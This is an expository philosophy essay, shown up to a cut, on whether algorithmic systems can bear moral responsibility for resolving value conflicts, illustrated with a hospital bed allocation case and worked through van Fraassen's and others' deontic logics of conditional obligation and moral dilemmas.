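# Whether Algorithmic Systems Can Be Morally Responsible for Resolving Conflicts of Value

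## What the question asks

Moral responsibility is a relation between an agent and something it has done that makes it fitting for others to praise the agent, blame it or ask for its reasons. Philosophers developed the idea for human beings, but computer programs now select among people who want the same loan, job or hospital bed. The question is whether a program could also be responsible for its selections. It is hardest to answer when values conflict, so that any choice gives up something worth having.

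Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and a program that assigns it. The hospital promised the bed to Ana, but Ben would benefit from it more. The program gives the bed to one of them, and the hospital then either apologizes to the other or does not. In each of these four possible outcomes, the hospital either breaks its promise to Ana or gives up the greater benefit to Ben.

The case raises three questions. The first is which patient ought to get the bed, and whether the other is owed an apology. The second is who is responsible for deciding: the program, the clinician on duty, the managers who bought the software, or the people who wrote it. The third is who is responsible for the loss to Ana or Ben, whichever of them goes without the bed.

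On an ordinary ward, the same doctor often works out what to do, has the job of deciding and hears the complaint afterwards. This makes it easy to confuse the questions of what should be done, who has the authority to decide and who should answer for the result. But a doctor who decides wrongly because somebody falsified the patient's record may deserve no blame, and a hospital can reach the right answer by a procedure that nobody had the authority to use. Ordinary language adds to the confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out that people who say a country has "a moral responsibility" to help another usually mean that it ought to help. Similarly, "The hospital has a responsibility to treat Ben" means that the hospital ought to treat him, and leaves open who should answer for the result.

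### Value conflict and conditional obligation

In a value conflict, every available option serves some relevant value less well than another option would. Giving the bed to Ana would do more to keep promises, while giving it to Ben would do more for patients' health. Scarcity alone does not create a value conflict. If only benefit to patients mattered, Ana would still lose out when Ben got the bed, but the hospital would have served that value as well as it could.

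A value conflict can also have an easy answer. If Ben would die without the bed and Ana could recover safely on another ward, few people would hesitate to break the promise. The promise would still count for something, and Ana could reasonably expect an apology.

The apology involves a different kind of "ought", a conditional obligation, which is what ought to be done given that some condition holds. Logicians write O(A/B) to mean that, given B, A ought to be the case. Van Fraassen's example in *The Logic of Conditional Obligation* (1972) is that nobody ought to steal, but a person who has stolen ought to make restitution. David Lewis gives a similar example in *Semantic analyses for dyadic deontic logic*, where nobody ought to rob you, but given that somebody has, somebody ought to help you. After the robbery, the best possibilities are no longer available, and in the best of those that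 remain, somebody helps you.

Suppose the hospital ought to have kept its promise to Ana, but Ben has the bed. The hospital then ought to apologize to Ana, but it does not follow that it ought to break the promise and apologize. Van Fraassen's rough gloss on such a conditional "ought" statement is "Given C, to maximize value requires that A". The formal definition builds on the idea that a single scale ranks the possible outcomes from better to worse.

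Adding a condition can cancel a conditional obligation. If Ben has the bed, the hospital ought to apologize to Ana. If Ana is also unconscious, the hospital cannot apologize to her, and perhaps it ought to speak to her family. Van Fraassen therefore separates theoretical judgments about what ought to be so under a stated condition from the practical judgment about what to do now. A practical judgment is sound only if it is based on everything the decider knows will hold whatever she does. A program that receives both patients' test results but no record of the promise can therefore give an answer that is correct for its inputs but wrong for the hospital. Whether anyone is at fault then depends on why the record was missing.

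### Senses of responsibility

Philosophers disagree about how many senses "responsible" has. Tognazzini's *Responsibility* (2013) separates four, and Vincent's *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (2010) separates six. Five senses matter in the hospital bed case.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. Tognazzini imagines a guest who knocks over an expensive vase at a party. The guest's movement is responsible for the breakage in the same sense that a weather system is responsible for a humid summer: it caused it. A host who angrily asks who is responsible also wants to know whose fault it was, and perhaps who will pay. If Ana goes without a bed because of the program's output, the program is causally responsible for her loss. So are the people who installed it and whatever filled the other beds.

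Responsibility can also mean a duty for the future, usually one that comes with a role. A parent is responsible for caring for a child, and the head of an intensive-care unit is responsible for seeing that beds go to the right patients. They have these duties before anything goes wrong. Neglecting such a duty is a common way to become responsible for the harm that follows.

An agent is answerable for a decision when others can fairly ask for the reasons behind it. Ana's family can ask the doctor who decided why the promise was overridden. If the doctor has an excellent reply, nobody has grounds to blame her, but she was still answerable. Philosophers use the word in different ways. David Shoemaker ties it to an agent's judgments about what is worth doing, which he distinguishes from the agent's character and regard for other people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Angela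 Smith and Pamela Hieronymi use it for something closer to moral responsibility as a whole.

An agent is responsible in the sense of blameworthiness if it would deserve blame for the act. Blame here includes resentment and indignation, and often makes the agent liable to sanctions. Tognazzini explains the difference between answerability and blameworthiness with Gary Watson's case of a vicious criminal who had an abusive childhood. The crimes express what the man stands for, so they are his own in a way that an animal's attacks are not, and he is answerable for them. But many people pity him when they learn how he grew up, and doubt that he deserves full condemnation.

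Finally, someone is legally liable for a harm if the state can force them to remedy it. Liability often follows fault, but the law can also impose it without fault. The company that sold the hospital its program might have to compensate Ana's family even if nobody at the company did anything wrong, so a judgment against the company would not show that the company or the program was to blame.

The dispute about artificial systems concerns answerability and blameworthiness. Philosophers disagree about whether asking for a program's reasons could be more than asking for a technical diagnosis, and whether blaming a program could ever be fitting, rather than just a way to vent frustration. Nobody doubts that a program can cause a loss, and a legislature can decide by law who pays for it. A hospital can also give software a task, but the task is a duty for the software only if software can owe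 anybody anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023) reports that most philosophers at the time of the revision would not call the computer technologies of that time moral agents, if the term implied that people could hold them morally responsible.

### What makes an agent blameworthy

Most accounts of blameworthiness require agency, control and knowledge.

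Agency means that the candidate can act for reasons, including moral ones. Very young children and animals generally do not meet this condition. Philosophers disagree about how much moral understanding agency requires. Susan Wolf describes JoJo, whom a sadistic dictator raised to be like himself. JoJo does exactly what he wants and is glad to be the man he is, but his upbringing left him unable to see that torturing his subjects is wrong. Wolf argues that it may be unfair to hold him responsible. Her opponents reply that JoJo's acts show what he thinks of other people, and that this is enough for blame.

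Control means that what happened depended on the agent in the right way. Van de Poel and Sand call it a common assumption that people cannot be responsible for what is beyond their control. In John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's influential account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, control requires that the process behind an action respond to reasons, including moral ones, in an intelligible pattern. A clinician hypnotized to give Ben the bed lacks this control, because she would give it to him whatever the reasons against it. The account does not require that the agent could have done otherwise on that occasion, so a mechanism that fixes an outcome in advance does not by itself rule out control.

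A value conflict complicates this condition. Nobody in the hospital can change the fact that there is only one bed, so some loss is unavoidable, but the decider does control which loss it will be.

Knowledge means that the agent was aware, or on some views could have been aware, of what it was doing and of what made it wrong. Someone who flips a switch with no reason to expect that it will set off an explosion has caused the explosion but is probably not to blame for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that Neil Levy, Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman trace all blame for wrongdoing to some act that the agent did while consciously believing it to be wrong. On their view, a clinician who resolves a value conflict by sincerely concluding that Ben should have the bed is not to blame even if she is mistaken, unless her mistake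 stems from something earlier that she knew she should not do. Critics think that this view excuses far too many people, and some say that the capacity to notice the wrong is enough.

Both camps accept that a person's responsibility for an act can depend on an earlier choice. A pilot who begins take-off without knowing that the plane's controls are still locked is blameworthy if she is blameworthy for not knowing. Likewise, if the designer of the hospital's program left promises out of its data because including them was tedious, we should examine that choice, which she may have made years before Ana fell ill.

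Some researchers have tried to state such conditions exactly enough to apply them to machines. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) uses causal models to define two of them mathematically: that the action caused the outcome, and that the agent was aware "in some form or other" of its possible moral consequences. The causal condition can be applied to a program without much trouble. People will disagree about the awareness condition, because a program can store a forecast of Ana's death, and much of the dispute is about whether that counts as awareness of a moral consequence.

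### Why the three questions belong together

How much there is to be responsible for depends partly on whether the values at stake, together with the facts, fix one right answer. If they did so in every case, somebody would still have to find out what the values were and how the outcomes ranked under them. After that, a program could compute who gets the bed, and there would be little left to be responsible for beyond computing correctly. Ana's family could dispute the allocation as they might dispute a bill, by checking the entries and the arithmetic.

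Some responsibility would remain even when a rule is obviously correct. A nurse who follows such a rule still acts, and her colleagues can credit her for following it under pressure or blame her for refusing. But she would be responsible only for carrying out the answer, and nobody would be responsible for having settled it.

Suppose instead that the promise and the medical benefit both count, but nothing about them determines which counts for more in this case. The program still prints a name, and a hospital that sees only the output cannot tell whether the values determined the answer. Here something else did, such as a weight that a designer typed in, a pattern in the past decisions from which the program learned, a rule for breaking ties, or a random draw. The family can now ask why the program used that weight and not another, and checking the arithmetic will not answer that question.

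If a hospital committee debated and set the weight, the family can ask the committee to answer for it, but if the weight emerged from training data and nobody ever considered it, they may find no person who made the choice. If the program cannot answer for it either, the result is what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which neither the system nor any human seems to be responsible. When values leave a decision unsettled, it matters whether whatever settles it is the sort of thing that can have reasons. Unsettled values alone do not prove that a human must make the decision, since a coin toss could settle it.

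Responsibility for the loss also depends on whether the values required a particular choice. If they required that Ben get the bed, Ana's loss resulted from a correct decision. The hospital may owe her an apology over the promise, but it can fully explain why she went without. If the values left the matter open, whoever settled it could have given Ana the bed and done nothing wrong. Her family therefore has more reason to ask for an explanation, but less reason to blame anyone for choosing Ben, because that choice was not wrong either and Ben's family could have made the same complaint if Ana had been given the bed.

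## How a single ranking of outcomes fixes conditional obligations

Suppose everyone accepted a single ranking of the four possible outcomes of the hospital case, from best to worst. If the hospital ought always to do what is best, the ranking would determine all of its duties, including what it owes Ana once it has let her down. We can prove this in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The proof needs a notation for conditional obligations, which dates from the 1950s, and a definition of when such an obligation holds.

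### What a plain "ought" leaves out

The simplest deontic logic has a single operator, O(A), which means "it ought to be that A". To interpret it, logicians consider all the ways things could go, which they call possible worlds, and count some of them as ideal. O(A) is true if A holds in every ideal world. There is always at least one ideal world, so A and not-A cannot both be obligatory.

There are two obvious ways to translate "the hospital ought to apologize if Ben has the bed" into this language. As van Fraassen pointed out, both fail if in every ideal world Ana has the bed and nobody apologizes.

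One translation is "it ought to be that, if Ben has the bed, the hospital apologizes". This is trivially true, because Ben does not have the bed in any ideal world, and in elementary logic a conditional is true whenever its first half is false. "It ought to be that, if Ben has the bed, the hospital shreds its record of the promise" is true for the same reason. The alternative is "if Ben has the bed, it ought to be that the hospital apologizes". Once Ben has the bed, it follows that the hospital ought to apologize, without qualification. But nobody apologizes in any ideal world, so it also follows that the hospital ought not to apologize, which is a contradiction.

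A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that arises from the breach of another duty. Roderick Chisholm gave the standard example in 1963. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. In fact, he does not go. These four statements seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) goes through the ways of writing them with a plain "ought" and shows that each version either produces a contradiction or makes one of the statements redundant.

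The problem comes from sorting worlds into only two classes. If the hospital breaks its promise and apologizes, things are still not as they should be, but better than if it had not apologized. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) therefore concludes that any account of these duties has to distinguish several levels of preferability.

Georg Henrik von Wright, who founded modern deontic logic, introduced the two-place operator O(A/B) for conditional obligation in 1956, as McNamara and Prakken recount in their introduction to the field. He treated conditional obligation as basic rather than building it from a plain "ought" and an ordinary "if", so the plain O(A) is the special case in which the condition is trivially true. This settles the notation but not which conditional obligations hold. Von Wright proposed some axioms, but van Fraassen showed that, when combined with the principle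 that whatever a duty logically requires is also a duty, they have the unwelcome implication that a duty under one condition survives the addition of any other condition.

### When a conditional obligation is true

Van Fraassen's solution was to give each possible outcome a value. If B will hold whatever we do, the most we can do is aim for the highest value among the outcomes in which B holds. The conditional obligation O(A/B) is therefore true when some outcome with both A and B has a higher value than any outcome with B but not A.

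Bengt Hansson had published a similar rule in 1969. *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic* (Parent, 2021) surveys his version, on which O(A/B) is true when A holds in all of the best worlds in which B holds. If there are finitely many outcomes and every two of them can be ranked, the two rules agree about any condition that could hold. They differ when outcomes get better without end. There is then no best world, and since anything is true of every member of an empty set, Hansson's rule makes everything obligatory, while van Fraassen's does not.

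David Lewis's 1974 paper, reprinted in *Papers in ethics and social philosophy* (Lewis 2000), uses essentially van Fraassen's condition. Lewis thought that endless series of better worlds were a serious possibility, although they have an odd consequence. If a larger gift to charity were always better, a donor ought to give more than one dollar, more than two dollars, and so on for every number, but no gift would satisfy all of these duties. Lewis proved that allowing such series does not change which sentences are logically valid.

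Van Fraassen warned that likelihood poses a problem for his rule. If breaking the bank at a casino would pay for unrivalled philanthropy, the highest-valued outcome requires gambling, so the rule seems to make gambling a duty. John Horty later made a similar objection with smaller stakes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. A man with $5 can keep it or make a bet that will either double it or lose it. The best outcome is to have $10, which he can reach only by betting, yet it seems false that he ought to bet. Van Fraassen's own answer was that the values must already take the odds into account, measuring how good an option is given everything that might come of it, not just how well it could turn out.

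### The hospital case on a promise-keeping scale

The following values are invented and measure only how well the hospital handles its promises. The apology goes to whichever patient does not get the bed.

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Ana gets the bed, no apology | 10 |
| Ana gets the bed, apology to Ben | 9 |
| Ben gets the bed, apology to Ana | 6 |
| Ben gets the bed, no apology | 2 |

An apology to Ben costs a point because the hospital promised him nothing, and apologizing suggests that it did.

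With no condition in place, we consider all four outcomes. The best outcome in which Ana gets the bed is worth 10, and the best in which Ben gets it is worth 6, so Ana ought to get the bed.

If Ben gets the bed, the two remaining outcomes are worth 6 and 2. The better one includes an apology, so the hospital ought to apologize. If Ana gets the bed instead, the remaining outcomes are worth 10 and 9, and the hospital owes no apology. Van Fraassen's rule even implies that the hospital ought not to apologize, because a one-point difference is enough to create a duty.

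The hospital also has an unconditional obligation not to apologize, since the best outcome overall contains no apology. This no longer contradicts the duty to apologize given that Ben has the bed, as it did with the plain "ought", because only the duty to apologize is now conditional.

Only the order of the values matters, so replacing 10, 9, 6 and 2 with 1,000, 12, 11 and 0 changes none of the results. If we swap the values of the two outcomes in which Ana gets the bed, the hospital ought to apologize to Ben. If we make them equal, it may apologize or not. A scale that measured only the patients' health and comfort might put Ben with an apology first, then Ben without one, then Ana with an apology, then Ana without one. On that scale, the hospital ought to give Ben the bed, and it ought to apologize whoever gets it.

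Once the order is settled, the rule determines whether any given act is obligatory under any condition that at least one outcome satisfies. The ranking can also be derived from the obligations. Van Fraassen defined "A is better than B" to mean that, given A or B, it ought not to be B. In the hospital case, we could therefore recover the whole ranking by asking, for each of the six pairs of outcomes, which ought to happen given that one of them will. So a hospital that has settled all of its conditional obligations in a way that fits van Fraassen's axioms has adopted a ranking, even if nobody there has assigned numbers to the outcomes.

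Van Fraassen called his system CD. Its main principles are easy to put into words:

- A and not-A cannot both be what ought to be the case under the same condition.
- If A ought to be the case under some condition, and A logically requires B, then B ought to be the case under that condition too.
- If A and B each ought to be the case under some condition, they ought to be the case together.
- "Better than" is transitive, and if A is no better than B, then whatever is better than B is also better than A.

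He proved that a sentence can be derived from the axioms exactly when it holds in every ranking of this kind. Lewis proved that a mechanical test can decide which sentences are valid in his versions of the logic. If a sentence is false in some ranking, it is false in one with at most 2ⁿ worlds, where n is the number of sentences it contains, including itself, so a search for a counterexample must eventually end. Parent describes how Christoph Benzmüller and colleagues encoded a related logic in Isabelle/HOL, a proof-checking program with a companion program that looks for counterexamples. A machine can therefore derive a list of duties from a ranking.

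Results like these show only what follows from an assumption. The table proves that the hospital's three duties are consistent, because it describes a situation in which all three hold, but it doesn't prove that the hospital has those duties. The health-and-comfort ranking is just as sound logically, and the method gives no reason to prefer either ranking. Lewis stated explicitly that he was not addressing the "nature, source, or justifiability" of the evaluations. The method also provides no evidence that there is a single correct ranking, since it starts by assuming one.

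### How a further fact can cancel a duty

The duty to apologize to Ana lapses if she is unconscious. Van Fraassen took an example with the same structure from Lawrence Powers. John Doe and Suzy Mae have broken a duty, and as a result John ought to marry her. But John has also shot Suzy Mae, so he cannot marry her. The best outcomes given only the first breach include a marriage, but no outcome does given the shooting as well, so the duty to marry lapses.

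A duty can also lapse when the act is still possible. In McNamara and Prakken's example, I should let you use my salt shaker if you ask, but not if you ask and I know it contains a deadly poison. Likewise, suppose Ana has a heart condition, and the shock of learning why she has no hospital bed would endanger her. An apology would then be worth only 1, while silence would still be worth 2. Given only that Ben has the bed, the best outcome is an apology to a healthy Ana, worth 6, so the hospital ought to apologize. Given that Ben has the bed and Ana's heart is weak, the hospital ought to say nothing for now. Both obligations follow from the same ranking, because the second condition rules out the outcome in which Ana is healthy and receives an apology.

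The hospital needs to know which conditional obligation to act on. Van Fraassen borrowed his answer from Rudolf Carnap, who had faced the same problem with probability. The probability of rain given a clear sky differs from the probability given a clear sky and a falling barometer, and Carnap held that one should use the probability conditional on all the evidence. Van Fraassen applied the same rule to duties by requiring a practical judgment to take into account everything the decider knows will hold regardless of what she does. Following this rule can never produce conflicting advice, because O(A/B) and O(not-A/B) cannot both be true.

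Without the words "regardless of what she does", people could create duties by resolving to do wrong. Zimmerman (1995), in *Prima Facie Obligation and Doing the Best One Can*, describes Matt, who ought to attend a meeting in Los Angeles and, if he does not, ought to attend one in Chicago at the same time. Matt is not going to catch his flight to Los Angeles, but he still could, so it does not follow that he ought to go to Chicago. In James Forrester's case of the gentle murderer, Smith ought to kill his mother gently if he kills her, but his intention to kill her does not make a gentle killing his duty, because he can still refrain.

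The clinician who assigns the bed is in the same position. While the bed is still free, her duty is to give it to Ana. Even if she is going to give it to Ben anyway, it does not follow that her only duty is to apologize well. The duty to apologize replaces the duty to give Ana the bed when Ben is in it and nobody can move him.

### Constraints and acts beyond duty

So far, the hospital's duty has always been to bring about the best outcome available. Many people reject this because they believe in moral constraints, which forbid an agent to do certain things even when doing them would prevent others from doing more of the same. Bernard Williams imagined a traveller, Jim, who finds a captain about to shoot a group of captives. The captain will spare the rest if Jim kills one of them. Jim should shoot if we only count murders, but he should refuse if there is a constraint against killing.

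A ranking can accommodate this if it is Jim's own ranking. Zimmerman defends the view that people ought to do the best they can. His definition of obligation has nearly the same form as van Fraassen's, except that it uses the value of each world for a particular person at a particular time. A killing by Jim can then count for much more in Jim's ranking than a killing by the captain. Zimmerman argues that even Kant's ethics, usually seen as the opposite of maximizing value, could fit this pattern. A very strict Kantian might give a value of 1 to worlds in which the agent breaks no moral rule and 0 to all others. A milder one might count the breaches, or weight some more heavily than others.

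Under the strict version, if the hospital has broken its promise, it scores 0 whether or not it apologizes, so it has no duty to apologize. This repeats the old division into ideal and non-ideal worlds. Counting breaches restores the duty, because the hospital commits two breaches if it breaks the promise and stays silent, but only one if it apologizes.

Constraints therefore do not refute the claim that some ranking fits our duties, but they make the claim less informative. According to the axiological thesis, there is a scale of values on which an act is a duty exactly when it ranks above the alternatives overall. If we may give Jim a scale on which his own killings count extra, we have built the constraint into the scale, so the scale cannot explain why Jim has the duty. Everyone also no longer shares a single ranking. One hospital might program its software to minimize broken promises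 across the region, while another programs it never to break its own promises. Both hospitals have supplied a ranking, but the two programs will sometimes give the bed to different patients.

Acts beyond duty pose a harder problem. Suppose an off-duty nurse could look after Ben at home for a week, unpaid, so that he gets the care he needs and Ana gets the bed. Any scale that counts both patients' needs and gives little weight to the nurse's free time ranks this outcome highest. By van Fraassen's rule, she therefore ought to do it. But most of us would call her offer generous because she had no duty to make it.

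One reply is that "ought" is weaker than "must". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it makes sense to tell someone she can skip a meeting although she ought to attend. Perhaps the nurse ought to volunteer in the sense that volunteering would be best, but doesn't have to. I think this saves the rule but leaves a problem about blame. We blame people for failing to do what they had to do, and we can't determine how much they had to do from a ranking that identifies only the best option.

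Drawing that line takes more than a ranking. Paul McNamara's work starts from the everyday phrase "the least you can do", which picks out the lowest option that is still acceptable. Going beyond duty means doing better than that minimum. Sven Ove Hansson (2002), in *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics*, proposes a looser link between value and duty: anything better than something permitted is also permitted.

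The hospital has four possible outcomes, so this principle allows four cutoffs for what counts as acceptable. If only the outcome worth 10 is acceptable, we get van Fraassen's results again. If 9 is also acceptable, Ana must get the bed, but the hospital may apologize to Ben as a courtesy. If 6 is acceptable too, the hospital may give the bed to Ben as long as it apologizes to Ana. If even 2 is acceptable, any of the four outcomes is permissible. Since the duties change while the ranking stays the same, the ranking determines what the hospital must do only if we add that nothing short of the best is permissible.

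### Exceptions and the assumption of one order

Ordinary rules with exceptions also cause trouble. In Horty's example from etiquette, you ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to. On a single ranking, nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds, while everyone does in the best worlds with asparagus. These two groups of worlds cannot overlap, so the best worlds contain no asparagus, which implies that you ought not to be served any. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, calls this treatment of a harmless exception as a violation the fallacy of the prohibited exception.

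Parent's remedy uses two rankings, one for how good a world is and another for how normal it is. Under it, following a specific rule that overrides a general one no longer counts as breaking the general rule. Other logicians start from an explicit list of rules instead of a ranking. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) applies this approach to a manager who ought to review a budget and, if she does not, ought not to submit it for approval. These systems can still represent duties that arise when another duty is breached, so one can accept such duties without accepting a single ranking of outcomes.

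Van Fraassen set out his own doubts in a postscript. One concerned the formula O(B/B), which is almost always true in his system. Here it means that, given that Ben has the bed, Ben ought to have the bed. Van Fraassen accepted this as a way of saying that we must now make the best of things, but noted that it leaves out much of what we want to say about the situation, including what the hospital ought to have done. Zimmerman's definition avoids the formula because it requires that the agent could still act otherwise while the condition holds.

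Van Fraassen also had doubts about the single order itself. Because his system puts all values on one line, it can never contain two duties that conflict under the same condition. People often seem to have such duties, so he concluded that he had described only the obligations that remain after somebody has resolved the conflict. Courts can reinterpret laws that conflict, but he pointed out that morality has no courts. The promise-keeping scale, for example, gives the bed to Ana because it ignores how much more Ben would benefit. A scale that counted both the promise and the benefit would need somebody to decide how much a promise is worth in health. Lewis asked whether values too diverse to lump together are also too diverse to rank, and by 1973 van Fraassen was attacking the axiological thesis itself.

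## What conflicting values leave undecided

In van Fraassen's 1972 logic, one outcome can have several values at once. Giving Ana the bed could have one value as a kept promise and another as medical care. But van Fraassen assumed that all these values lie on a single line, so of any two different values, one is higher, even when one comes from keeping a promise and the other from medical care.

Dilemmas cannot arise on such a line. Suppose Ana ought to get the bed under some condition C. Then some outcome in which she gets it has a higher value than any outcome in which she does not. If she also ought not to get it under C, some outcome in which she goes without has a higher value than any outcome in which she gets it. Each value would then have to be higher than the other, which is impossible. So O(A/C) and O(not-A/C) can never both hold.

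The system still allows many everyday conflicts. Van Fraassen read "Thou shalt not kill" as the claim that, other things being equal, it is better not to kill than to kill, which leaves open that special circumstances could justify killing. Likewise, the hospital's duty to keep its promise can lapse if Ben would die without the bed. The system excludes a conflict only when C includes everything relevant: the promise, Ben's greater benefit and the fact that there is only one bed.

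### The case against a single scale

A year later, in *Values and the Heart's Command* (1973), van Fraassen argued that a logic of obligation should not exclude such conflicts either. He was arguing against the axiological thesis, which his own system had built in. Innala (2000) sets out the reasoning in *On the Non-Neutrality of Deontic Logic*. Some people believe that certain moral conflicts have no resolution, which is a tenable position in ethics, but the axiological thesis rules it out. Metaethics, which studies what moral claims are and not which of them are true, should not rule out any tenable position in ethics. The axiological thesis therefore does not belong to metaethics, and a logic of obligation should be founded only on metaethics.

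This argument requires only that the idea of unresolvable conflicts is defensible. It does not show that such conflicts exist or that the hospital faces one.

Innala calls even that premise controversial but accepts it for the sake of argument, and objects to the demand for neutrality, which other branches of logic would also fail to meet. A logic of time suited to Newton's universe differs considerably from one suited to Einstein's. One survey of quantified modal logic, which combines "necessarily" and "possibly" with "all" and "some", covers eleven systems, each with its own philosophical motivation. Even classical logic excludes theories on which some contradictions are true. Innala argues that if we keep these logics despite their commitments, we can also keep a logic of obligation that assumes an ordering of outcomes.

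That seems right, but it means that anyone who uses the logic to make decisions, such as a hospital that derives its duties from one ranking, has already taken a side on whether moral conflicts can be unresolvable. The hospital cannot then cite the absence of contradictions among its duties as evidence for that side, because the ranking would have prevented contradictions whether or not that side is correct.

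Van Fraassen's alternative starts from imperatives, which are commands in force for an agent, whatever their source. Imperatives from different sources can clash, as when a promise gives rise to "Give Ana the bed" and medicine to "Give the bed to the patient who would benefit most". On the simplest version, A ought to be the case if the agent can fulfil some imperative only when A is the case. The hospital then ought to give Ana the bed and also ought to give it to Ben, although it cannot do both.

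### Combining duties that clash

A logic that allows two duties to conflict needs a rule for combining them, and the obvious rules fail. If any two duties can be combined into one, then "Ana ought to get the bed" and "Ana ought not to get the bed" together imply that Ana ought both to get it and not to get it, a duty that is impossible to fulfill.

If we may never combine duties, we lose inferences that people rely on. *Two-Phase Deontic Logic* (van der Torre and Tan, 2000) gives the example of somebody who ought to honour his father or his mother, and who ought not to honour his mother. It should follow that he ought to honour his father, but we have to combine the two duties to reach that conclusion.

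The natural compromise is to combine duties only when the agent could fulfil both. This gives the right answer about the father, but van der Torre and Tan show that it also lets any dilemma imply that anything at all ought to be the case. This problem, which they call van Fraassen's paradox, also depends on the principle of weakening, which says that if A ought to be the case, then "A or B" ought to be the case too.

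Suppose again that Ana ought to get the bed and also ought not to get it. By weakening, it ought to be that either Ana gets the bed or the hospital sells its ambulances. The hospital could fulfil both this duty and its duty not to give Ana the bed, so we may combine them. The hospital therefore ought to sell its ambulances. The same argument works for any other act, so a single dilemma would make everything obligatory.

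Van Fraassen avoided this by going back to the imperatives. He gave each possible outcome a score, which is the set of imperatives it fulfils. A ought to be the case if some outcome with A fulfils a set of imperatives that no outcome without A fulfils in full. The son can fulfil both imperatives about his parents by honouring only his father, but he can't fulfil both if he neglects his father, so he ought to honour him. The hospital can fulfil the imperative to keep the promise only by giving Ana the bed, and the medical imperative only by giving it to Ben, so both conflicting duties hold. But it has no duty to sell its ambulances, because any set of imperatives it can fulfil while selling them can also be fulfilled without the sale.

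This rule works, but applying it requires knowing the imperatives, not just the duties that result from them. Van Fraassen wondered whether the logic of "ought" could be formulated without imperatives. He thought the logic of a single scale was substantially correct in simple cases, but he left open the question, "can we state precisely when we find ourselves in such a simple case?"

Van der Torre and Tan answer by requiring all combining of duties to come before any weakening. This allows the good inference about the father, which combines two duties and then weakens the result. It blocks the bad inference about the ambulances, which weakens a duty and then combines it with another. They enforce this order by using two kinds of obligation. The duties we start from are of the first kind, which we can combine but not weaken. We can convert any obligation of the first kind into the second kind,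 which we can weaken but not combine.

The restriction stops the paradox without mentioning imperatives, although the starting duties play much the same role as van Fraassen's imperatives. The hospital must still keep track of which duties it began with and which it inferred. A list that mixes the two, like a policy manual that several departments have edited over many years, may no longer show which are which, and the hospital needs that information to reason safely.

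### Two duties, or one duty to choose

John Horty connected van Fraassen's proposal to default logic, which computer scientists developed for rules such as "birds fly" that we apply until we learn that the bird is a penguin. When defaults clash, we can look at the largest sets of them that we can apply together without contradiction. The hospital case has two such sets, one containing the imperative about the promise and the other the imperative about medical benefit.

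Horty described two ways to get duties from these sets. On one account, an act is a duty if at least one set requires it. The hospital then ought to give Ana the bed and ought to give it to Ben, so it violates a duty whatever it does. On the other account, an act is a duty only if every set requires it. The hospital then has no duty to give the bed to Ana in particular, or to Ben, but it does have a duty to give it to one of them, and it violates no duty by choosing either. If there is also an imperative to write down the reason for the decision, both sets will contain it, so writing down the reason is a duty on both accounts.

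Each account has a problem. If both duties hold, a clinician ought to do two things but can do only one. If only the duty to choose one patient holds, it is harder to explain why Ana is owed anything when Ben gets the bed, since the hospital had no duty to give it to her. A defender of the second account can reply that the promise still gave Ana a claim, and that a claim can call for an apology even when it does not prevail.

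That reply uses a distinction that many philosophers think removes the puzzle. They hold that "ought" has two senses. In one, "The hospital ought to give Ana the bed" means that something real, such as the promise, counts in favour of doing so. In the other, it means that the hospital ought to give her the bed all things considered. On this view, only oughts of the first kind can clash, as reasons often do. Philippa Foot, John Searle, Judith Jarvis Thomson, David Brink and Paul Pietroski all draw roughly this distinction. Searle, for example, distinguished having an obligation from what one ought to do all things considered, and insisted that an outweighed obligation is still a real one. Brink argued that when neither of two obligations outweighs the other, the agent's duty, all things considered, is to fulfil one or the other.

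The distinction explains how the hospital can say both "We ought to keep our promise" and "We ought to give Ben the bed" without contradicting itself. It doesn't determine which patient the clinician should choose, because somebody still has to reach an overall verdict from the reasons. It also doesn't show that there is always a verdict in favour of one patient.

Isaac Levi (1986), in *Hard Choices*, accepts that conflicts can remain unresolved and that this refutes the axiological thesis, but thinks that van Fraassen blamed the wrong principle. In the traditional logic, two acts cannot both be obligatory if the agent cannot do both. Van Fraassen believed that this principle excludes unresolved conflict, and suspected that the people who devised the logic "had a certain ethical bias". Levi finds no reason to read the principle as excluding such conflict, and calls it "too trivial to be either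 in need of or worth rescuing".

Levi locates the conflict in the agent's values. He considers an agent who must choose exactly one of several options. While the conflict is unresolved, the agent has not narrowed the possible rankings of those options to one. An option is admissible if it is best on at least one of the remaining rankings. When two options are admissible, neither is obligatory, so the traditional principle holds and the conflict remains. Levi's treatment thus agrees with Horty's second account about the bed, but it compares rankings of outcomes instead of sets of imperatives.

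### Weighing the promise against the benefit

To see how much such a conflict leaves open, we can add a second invented scale to the hospital case, this one for benefit to the patients, including the comfort they would get from an apology. The last three columns show weighted sums of the two scales, with weight w on the promise scale and 1 − w on the benefit scale.

| Outcome | Promise | Benefit | w = 0.4 | w = 0.55 | w = 0.7 |
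|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gets the bed, no apology | 10 | 3 | 5.8 | 6.85 | 7.9 |
| Ana gets the bed, apology to Ben | 9 | 4 | 6.0 | 6.75 | 7.5 |
| Ben gets the bed, apology to Ana | 6 | 9 | 7.8 | 7.35 | 6.9 |
| Ben gets the bed, no apology | 2 | 8 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.8 |

If Ben gets the bed, apologizing to Ana is better on both scales, and therefore on every weighted combination of them. The hospital can be sure of this duty without knowing w. The scales differ on who should get the bed, and on whether the hospital should apologize to Ben if Ana gets it.

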